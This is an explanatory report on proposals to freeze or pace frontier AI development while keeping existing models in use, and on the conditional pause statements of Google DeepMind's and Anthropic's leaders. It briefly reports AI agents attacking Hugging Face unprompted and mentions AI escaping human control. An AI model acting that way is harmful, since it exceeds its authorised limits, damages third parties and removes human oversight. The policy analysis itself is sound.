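# Pausing frontier AI development while existing AI stays in use: proposals, conditions and the "if others pause" statements of Google DeepMind and Anthropic

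## What would be paused, and what would keep running?

A pause on frontier AI development is a proposed halt to building AI models more capable than today's. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build most of them. Campaigners and researchers have drafted several versions of the proposal since a 2023 open letter brought the idea to wide attention. Under many of them, developers would stop making stronger models, but people could keep using existing chatbots, coding assistants and medical tools. This kind of halt is called a capability freeze, or a pause if it is temporary.

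Advocates of pausing frontier development while keeping existing AI in use expect the worst harms from systems that nobody has built yet. Existing AI, meanwhile, already earns money and does useful work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, attribute most large-scale risks, from new biological weapons to systems that escape human control, to AI much more powerful than today's. Their draft treaty would halt dangerous capability gains "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reasons in a similar way about a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to.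 He writes that the economic damage was minimal, but that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. The incident also reveals a weakness in the argument, since existing AI carried out the attack.

### From training data to updates

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages that often overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey written for policymakers, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

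To develop a model, staff first collect text, images and other examples from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. A rule that limited only training would still allow this work. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from the AI Futures Project, lists this gap among the biggest pitfalls of a simple pause, because a company could spend the pause generating data to use afterward.

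Pre-training comes next, and is the stage a freeze would most clearly stop. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet a product.

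Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. It depends on how many chips run, how fast and for how long. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at half their top speed, need about a week for 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, 16,000 chips would need about ten weeks for 10^26. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that this figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first.

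The compute needed for a given ability falls as researchers find better methods, a trend called algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of threefold a year, while Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years at the threefold rate, or in about fourteen months at the sixtyfold rate. A freeze that capped compute but left research alone would therefore still allow AI to become more capable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) states that a compute limit by itself will not pause AI development, because data and algorithms keep improving.

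After pre-training, the developer refines the base model. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Kaplan says RL teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. A pause that banned all RL would therefore block the retraining that stops a model from helping with a weapon, while one that exempted RL would leave open one of the main routes to new abilities. The exemption would have mattered less a few years ago. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training then took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, but RL and other later methods can now use a significant amount too.

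Scher and colleagues would regulate training by how much computation it uses. They count any process that optimises a model's weights as training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of material. They would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and set a lower limit, 10^23, for further training of models that predate the treaty. Runs below 10^22 would need no approval. A hospital could therefore fine-tune an existing model on its X-ray images, or a bank on its loan files, without approval if the job used less computation than those sixteen chips can perform in a week. The same rule would apply to safety retraining. An international body could grant exceptions for bigger jobs, and the draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would instead decide what to pause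 by type of system, and would exempt narrow AI such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

Developers alternate between training a model and testing its safety until it meets their specifications. Safety tests of existing models would continue under a freeze. Safety research is harder to classify as paused or permitted. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, and expects regulators, who know less than the company doing the research, to have great trouble telling the two apart.

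The developer then builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. Some of this added software, called scaffolding, lets a model plan ahead and use tools. Scaffolding does not change the model's weights, and Scher and colleagues expressly exclude methods of that sort, such as prompting, from their definition of frontier methods. New software around an old model would therefore be lawful under their draft. Whether a freeze should cover scaffolding is open to dispute, because good scaffolding lets the same model do more, and a freeze defined by what AI can do would have to include it.

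Everyone in this debate takes "keeps running" to mean that customers can go on using existing models. When a person asks a chatbot to plan a trip, the trained model uses what it has learned to produce an answer. This use of a finished model is called inference, and it needs far less hardware than training. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. This difference makes it practical to pause training while ordinary use continues, because inspectors can watch a limited number of very large sites for forbidden training. In the simplest version that the AI Futures Project describes, companies could use their computing power only to serve outside customers, and any spare capacity would stand idle.

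Internal use, meaning developers' use of their own models, is the most contested item on the list. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that people increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate.

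If an existing model can do AI research, keeping it in use during a pause could still advance AI. Barnett would permit inference on today's systems because he judges that they are not catastrophically dangerous, but he classes any model able to automate AI research as dangerous and says its use would need monitoring. The AI Futures Project considers barring AI from AI research altogether, but prefers a milder rule that would allow only models whose training ended about nine months earlier. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, classify a company's own use of a model by purpose, counting it as capabilities work when it serves experiments on algorithms, data preparation or the training of stronger AI. They concede that a precise definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

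Developers keep changing a model after it goes on sale. Some changes, such as fixing a broken login page or connecting the model to a database of recent facts, pose no problem for a pause. Repeated small rounds of fine-tuning do, because abilities can accumulate across rounds even if the size of each round is limited. Developers also make cheaper versions, often by distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A freeze on frontier capability could allow distillation, since the teacher has to exist first and the student therefore cannot directly push the frontier forward. But distillation gives more people access to strong abilities. A cheaper model also frees chips for other work, and the AI Futures Project lists continuing gains in inference efficiency as a second pitfall of its simple pause.

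A freeze could draw the line between existing and new AI by date, so that any model finished before the agreement may run, or by level, so that developers who are behind may catch up with the leader but go no further. The two rules can give different results. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Under their treaty, those models could stay in use, but nobody could train another on the same scale. They set the threshold this low as a buffer against algorithmic progress.

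### Freeze, pacing, delayed release and shutdown

News reports often conflate four measures that stop different things. The example in the table's last column is an accountant who uses an AI assistant at work.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | What the accountant notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability freeze | Building models more capable than today's, including models for internal use | Use, repair and modest adaptation of existing models | The assistant works as before, and no stronger one arrives |
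| Pacing | Nothing outright; capabilities rise more slowly | Training, research and releases | The stronger assistant arrives in two years instead of one |
| Delayed release | The sale of one finished model | Testing, and often use by the developer's own staff | A stronger assistant exists, but the accountant cannot have it yet |
| Shutdown | The running of systems already in use | Possibly training, unless the chips go dark as well | The assistant no longer answers |

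The distinction between a freeze and pacing matters most in company leaders' statements. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" while arguing for a slowdown. The AI Futures Project, however, uses "pacing" for any control over when AI above a given level appears, and its first pacing option is a complete halt.

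A delayed release is the easiest of the four to mistake for a freeze, but it does much less. The stronger model already exists, and if the developer's researchers use it, work on its successor may even speed up. A delay in training can also be mistaken for a delayed release. In November 2026, Anthropic said that it would not begin pre-training its next model until January, at least six weeks later than planned. This was a small case of pacing, since one company postponed one stage of training. The headline of Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) could easily suggest that the company was holding back a finished product from customers. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly calls it a training delay.

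Few proposals start by shutting down existing AI. Barnett treats a shutdown as a last resort for states that do not trust each other's monitoring. They could power off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it, but they would lose the economic benefits of existing AI. A developer can also withdraw a single model that misbehaves and leave the rest running.

### The fear of stopping alone

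The main obstacle to a pause is each developer's fear of being the only one to stop. A developer that paused alone would lose ground to its rivals, and one of them might build the dangerous system anyway. Even PauseAI, which advocates a pause, says nobody can expect companies or countries to risk their competitive advantage for long while others carry on. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Amodei finds a coordinated slowdown attractive because developers would gain time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

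A developer can try to avoid this problem with a conditional pause, a promise to stop if the other major developers do the same. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said they could support a pause or slowdown on those terms, if someone can check that the others have stopped.

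## Which proposals would freeze capabilities but keep existing AI in use?

A company that promises to pause if its rivals do needs a definition of a pause that they all accept. Campaigners, researchers and two members of the US Congress have proposed several since 2023. These definitions differ in what they cap, whom they bind, what they still allow, and what would start and end the pause.

### The 2023 letter and PauseAI's ceiling

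The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". The pause would have applied only to training, so people could have kept using GPT-4 and other existing systems. The signatories hoped that developers would spend the time making those systems safer and agreeing on common safety rules.

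The letter had no legal force. None of the leading laboratories paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July 2023, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic went on to release models stronger than GPT-4. Later campaigners mostly stopped asking for a pause of a fixed number of months. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it.

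PauseAI's October 2024 proposal keeps the 2023 ceiling but drops the six-month limit. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 weights, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or has capabilities that experts expect to exceed GPT-4's. A treaty would bind all members of the United Nations, and a new agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve both large training runs and deployments. Governments would negotiate the treaty at a summit, though PauseAI urges the United States, or California alone, to begin at once. The pause might never end, since PauseAI accepts that nobody may ever find a way to make such systems safe.

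By late 2026 this ceiling is far below the frontier. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in March 2023 would take less than 2 × 10^23 in December 2026. A new model trained with that much compute would fall under the compute limit, but the capability test would still rule it out if it was any better than GPT-4. Companies therefore could not train replacements for many of the models they now sell, even if those replacements needed little compute.

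PauseAI exempts narrow medical tools but not general chatbots already on sale. The agency it proposes would allow a deployment only after testers had found no dangerous capabilities, and an existing chatbot might fail. PauseAI also suggests limiting the publication of methods that improve how finished models run, which could hold back faster or cheaper versions of current products.

### A treaty on training, chips and research

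The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the most detailed design for a freeze. The United States and China would lead a coalition and hold the first seats on its executive council. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and could impose sanctions on any that stayed out. Scher and colleagues want every country to join eventually. If the freeze bound only the two superpowers, they expect the next-best developer would catch up in a couple of years.

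The treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is well below the compute used to train frontier models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The coalition would monitor training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the ceiling. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They chose a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous, and the coalition could change it later.

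Enforcement would start with intelligence agencies and police locating existing AI chips, while the coalition tracked new ones as they left the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The rule would affect some ordinary users of AI. H100s commonly come in servers of eight, so a hospital that ran an open-weight model on three such servers would have to move them to a monitored site, where it could keep using the model under inspection.

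The coalition would also ban some research to keep better algorithms from undoing the compute limit. The ban would cover work that advances frontier AI and work that could defeat the monitoring, such as a way to train a large model on many small, scattered groups of chips. Scher and colleagues want the ban to be as narrow as possible and would draw on countries' experience of restricting research into nuclear and chemical weapons. Even a narrow ban could affect existing products, because a method that makes a chatbot cheaper to run may also be a way to train a stronger one.

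The freeze would end when researchers knew how to develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades. It would prevent useful AI from being built, and the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues also expect costs to industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information during inspections and some added risk of authoritarian control. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and suggest building up to the agreement in stages.

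### Breakout time

The treaty's drafters treat today's AI as safe to keep. A September 2026 proposal, rushed out before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, is less confident of that. It borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which negotiators designed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb so that other countries would have time to react if Iran broke its word. For AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled and well-funded team needed to get from the strongest permitted model to a gravely dangerous one, meaning one that could take control from humans or help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack.

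A simpler freeze could hold each company at the level it had already reached, or let laggards catch up to today's best model. If each company were held at its current level, the leader would keep its advantage, and a company six months behind could not build what its competitor was already selling, so it would have little reason to sign. If laggards could catch up, more companies might accept, but more of them would end up close to the forbidden level, and inspectors would have to distinguish permitted catch-up training from the start of a forbidden run. Both versions rest on the assumption that it is safe to stop at the level of today's best model.

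The breakout-time proposal drops that assumption because AI now helps to build AI. If each model speeds up work on its successor, going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous system takes less time than going from 60 to 80. A model at 80 percent might be harmless but still allow someone violating the pause to build a dangerous system before anyone noticed in time to stop them. The proposal therefore calls for keeping AI an estimated two to three years away from a dangerous system, in the hope that the true margin is at least one year. By its estimate, AI might be only one or two years from fully automating its own development, so the best models of September 2026 already failed this test. It suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

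Limits on chips could provide some of the same time. Allowing a stronger model but fewer chips per company might leave the same margin as allowing a weaker model and more chips. An overseeing authority would adjust both limits as conditions changed. If someone leaked a method that made algorithms 20 percent more efficient, the authority might order companies to delete their newest model and return to the previous one, and customers would lose the newer model even though it had caused no harm. The authority would have to base that order on an uncertain estimate. Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges and weigh its uranium, but there is no accepted way to measure how far a model is from a dangerous successor.

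### Plan A and Plan B

The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development before any treaty existed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls for this pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. That deal could be the project's own Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement, which Lifland calls Plan S.

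Under Plan B, if talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race whatever the United States offered, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down. This fallback is pacing rather than a freeze, since capabilities would rise again. Under either plan, Lifland aims to prevent the most dangerous AI until developers know with high confidence how to build it safely, which probably means many years of delay.

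If one country paused first, the negotiators would be under time pressure. If China is as far behind as Scher and colleagues estimate, the Americans would have about six months to reach a deal before they lost their lead. The Iran nuclear deal took about twenty months to negotiate after an interim agreement. The pause would cover research on algorithms as well as large training runs, but customers would probably notice little at first, because the project's simplest version lets companies keep serving them.

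### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would impose a freeze. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The ban covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could be easily modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause on advanced AI development would last until a new federal agency had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies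 a "corporate death penalty".

The bill's endorsers included staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and would apply to only one country.

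The bill's effect on existing AI depends on six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models can already do both, so Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current AI.

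The argument is strong for hacking, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The research trait is more open to dispute. "Automate" could mean doing the whole job, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's view that AI cannot yet build its successors without human intervention. "Greatly accelerate" is easier to satisfy, but a court would have to decide whether the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is enough.

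The sponsors' summary also partly supports a milder reading. Sanders and Casar would have the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. They seem to expect that developers could repair and keep some offending systems. A ban on possessing such systems fits badly with that plan unless the agency allows time for repairs. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone and thinks it might win Republican votes. The new bill would have to define that term, which the present bill uses once without a definition, according to Reason.

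### A speed limit instead

Amodei's outline for American legislation, published in November 2026, would instead make companies wait before using any frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones for AI research. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. If a company finished training Model 8, its researchers would have to keep using Model 7 to develop Model 9 for the next two or three months, although customers could already be using Model 8.

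The wait is one of five principles, alongside risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a broader commitment to pace the frontier. Amodei would also let the government block any release, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the provision that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. The Straits Times attributes the gap between that and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends to competitive pressure on AI companies.

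A waiting period delays the next generation less than one might expect, because research continues with a model that is only slightly weaker. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company might escape the rule by releasing many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" better than the last. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so the two sets of estimates are not independent and could share errors.

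People who would rather slow AI development than stop it argue that researchers may need stronger AI to learn how stronger AI fails, much as engineers could not have discovered every hazard of jet airliners by studying propeller planes. Better models could also bring new medicines and defences against misuse. Amodei also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. A slowdown has the practical advantage of needing no agreed end, so nobody would have to certify that the danger had passed. If developers took five to ten years to make as much progress as they made in 2025, workers could retrain and legislators could adapt.

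Supporters of a pause reply that if nobody can tell when it is safe to end one, nobody can tell whether it is safe to keep going at a lower speed either. Governments could lift a pause if safety research stalled for lack of stronger models, and researchers already have plenty to study, since existing models still misbehave in ways their makers cannot explain. A halt is also simpler to write into law than a rate of progress. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85, when the driver needs to stop.

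Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research needs. In a passage that Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects the work to take many years, longer than the American lead over China could last, and so considers an international agreement necessary. Nobody can reliably settle the question in advance, but the modelled delay from a 60-day wait is about four months, shorter than either Amodei's or Lifland's target.

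### Protection for existing uses

| Design | What it caps | Whom it binds | What stays allowed | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training anything stronger than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | Existing systems | Laboratories' consent or a government moratorium | The passing of at least six months |
| PauseAI | Training general AI stronger than GPT-4 | All UN members | Narrow AI, and models that pass the agency's tests | A treaty or national law | A guarantee of safety, with democratic control |
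| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unmonitored chips and some research | A coalition under the US and China, then all countries | Existing models and small training runs | A US–China agreement | Knowledge of how to build superintelligence safely |
| Breakout time | Models less than two to three years from a dangerous one | The US and China above all | Weaker models | A treaty | No fixed end; an authority moves the limit |
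| Plan A, with its opening pause | AI research, then the pace of development | American companies, then Chinese ones | Service to outside customers, in the simplest pause | A US pause, then a deal | High confidence in safe methods |
| Plan B | The pace of development | American companies, with efforts to slow China | Use and slow development | Failed talks with China | High confidence in safe methods |
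| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, "precursor" traits and advanced development | People and companies under US law | Disputed for current frontier models | Enactment | New federal rules for the pause; never for the ban |
| Speed limit | Use of a much stronger new model to improve its successors | US frontier developers | Other uses, training and releases, unless the government blocks them | Completion of each such model | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |

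Only Scher and colleagues make the continued use of existing AI an explicit aim of a freeze and write rules to allow it, though large users would have to accept inspectors. The speed limit would not affect customers, because the wait applies only to AI research. The 2023 signatories wanted to pause training and assumed that people would keep using existing systems. PauseAI takes much the same approach to general chatbots, but its deployment test could remove some of them from use. Lifland's account of Plans A and B contains no guarantee for current customers. The breakout-time proposal would deliberately withdraw some models. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill lists no exemption for products already on sale, so a company that wanted to keep its current models running would need the new agency and the courts to interpret the precursor traits in its favour.

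## What have the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would do if others paused?

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both refused to sign the 2023 letter. Since then each has said that a slower pace would be good if rivals kept to it too, and Hassabis has said he thinks he would advocate a pause that every big AI company joined. These are opinions, and the nearest thing to a company position is a June 2026 post in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. None of the statements commits either company to stop. Campaigners and headline writers have often made them sound firmer than they were, so the exact questions and answers matter.

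### From the 2023 letter to Davos

Hassabis later explained that he did not sign because "a six-month moratorium doesn't help". He said that only the signatories would have stopped, whereas the whole world needed to, including China, and that nobody had said who would monitor it. He also thought a pause could make matters worse. If AI research stopped for ten years while chips and data centres kept improving, a gifted programmer in a garage might have the computing power of a data centre by the end. The world would then depend on "random actors" rather than the few leading developers of 2023, who all knew each other.

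A pause that every developer joined and inspectors could verify would address the complaints about China and monitoring. To address the complaint about hardware, governments would also have to control who could hold advanced chips, as they would under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

Amodei rejected the 2023 proposal for a different reason. In his September 2026 essay, he writes that it "made little sense back then" because developers could not have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them to learn how to control later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now wants more time because he thinks researchers can learn a lot from the models of 2026.

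Hassabis made his best-known remark on pausing in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate for a pause in the development of bigger models, "to give regulation time to catch up" and society time to adjust, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. He said he had long hoped that the world's best scientists would take the final steps to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, in an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West was "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards.

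The journalist Robert Wright, in a newsletter excerpted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), noted that safety advocates applauded this answer online. He called it a pretty easy thing to say, since nobody expects all the other players to agree soon.

Chang asked Hassabis what he would advocate, and he answered for himself. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so a decision to stop training would not be his alone. Her question covered only bigger models, not products already on sale. His answer is best read as conditional, personal support for something close to a capability freeze.

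Hassabis and Amodei also spoke at a Davos session chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could get the transition right, but that this would require coordination. At the time, he expected AGI in five to ten years. Amodei, who thought it might take only one or two, said he preferred Hassabis's timetable and asked why developers could not slow down to match it.

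"Well, you could just slow down," said Minton Beddoes.

Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" for both sides to slow down. He proposed that the United States stop selling advanced chips to China. He said this would leave the competition between him and Hassabis, which he was very confident the two of them could work out.

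Hassabis and Amodei described different conditions. Hassabis wanted the whole world to agree. Amodei wanted China to fall far enough behind that the leading Western companies could slow down without China's agreement. That would take an export ban and an understanding among a few companies, but no treaty. He did not say how much Anthropic would slow down, or whether it would stop any of its work. At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI took longer. Hassabis said he would prefer that and thought it would be better for the world, and she told them that they could do something about it.

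### The pledge that protesters asked for

In September 2025, a campaign group called Stop the AI Race asked Hassabis to commit publicly to stopping if every other AI laboratory in the world also stopped. After Davos, the group counted his answer to Chang as a first step and made the same request to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. On its event page, the group calls this conditional pause a "pause in principle" and wants independent auditors to check compliance (Stop The AI Race, 2026).

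The marchers went from Anthropic's office in San Francisco to OpenAI and xAI on 21 March 2026. Stop The AI Race's event page later listed 189 people as having gone. That number counts registrations, and the organisers also took anonymous registrations on another site, so turnout could have been higher or lower.

The organisers told supporters that Amodei had already said at Davos he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. His statement in the joint session was weaker. He was confident that he and Hassabis could settle the competition between them once China could not buy the chips, but he spoke only of slowing down, not of pausing.

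None of the three chief executives is known to have made the pledge in reply. The group marched again on 11 July, from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's, with the same demand. The novelist Sloan (2026) writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that a march against AI in general would have held no appeal, but that this demand was impressively elegant. A company that accepted it would have to stop only if all its major rivals did too. That makes it easier to accept than the 2023 letter, though a pledge would do nothing by itself to get the rivals to join.

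### Anthropic's June statement

In February 2026, Amodei discussed a verified slowdown with China in an interview with The New York Times. That same month, Anthropic dropped its central promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. On 4 June, the company published its clearest statement about a joint pause in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. *When AI builds itself* mostly presents evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. By May 2026, for instance, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase.

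Favaro and Clark say it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that society and safety research could keep up. They write that if there were systems for checking that developers elsewhere had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Favaro and Clark attach several conditions to a pause. Multiple well-resourced developers, in multiple countries, would have to agree to stop on the same terms, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, all of which Favaro and Clark leave open. They acknowledge that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many ordinary uses, and that any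 developer that secretly continued could take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as proof that countries can build verification systems for complex technologies, but add that such systems took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long. The Council on Foreign Relations described the proposal as an extremely complex process of AI arms control.

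This statement carries more weight than a remark on a conference stage because the company published it and "we" means Anthropic. But its support is conditional, and "We expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's own behaviour. It gives no date, doesn't list which rivals would have to pause, and sets no consequence if the forecast proves wrong. Anthropic would also have wide discretion to decide that the condition had not been met. A developer a year behind might or might not be "near the frontier", and one company could find a set of inspections convincing that another thought worthless. Anthropic said it would not wait for anyone before researching the checking systems and organising talks with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies.

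At Davos, Hassabis wanted the whole world to agree. The June condition from Favaro and Clark requires agreement only from the developers at or near the frontier, which might mean fewer than ten companies. That makes it easier to meet, but it is also harder in one respect because it depends on verification systems that do not yet exist.

They also explain why Anthropic would not go first. They write that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change which company leads without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. That is a fair description once a rival has caught up, but until then a pause by the leading developer would hold back the frontier for about as long as its lead lasted.

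Favaro and Clark also consider what would happen if AI stopped improving. They mean a technical stall, which they think unlikely, but their reasoning applies equally to a negotiated freeze in which existing models stay in use. They would expect major changes in the world even at today's level of ability. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for securing important software, the model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, faster than people could repair them. Companies had also barely begun to reorganise their work around existing models. Of the three futures that Favaro and Clark discuss, this one would give governments and societies the most time to adapt.

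Some coverage went further than the post. In the headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), Fortune presented the company as urging a global pause, but it had asked for the ability to have one. OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and the French company Mistral, rivals whose cooperation Anthropic would need, did not immediately respond when reporters asked them about it, according to Dawn.

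### A regulator that could coordinate a slowdown

In July 2026, Hassabis published a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposing that the United States create a standards body for the most capable models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the American securities industry funds and the federal government oversees. The body would set benchmarks, and any organisation whose models met them would become a "Frontier Lab". These labs would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market.

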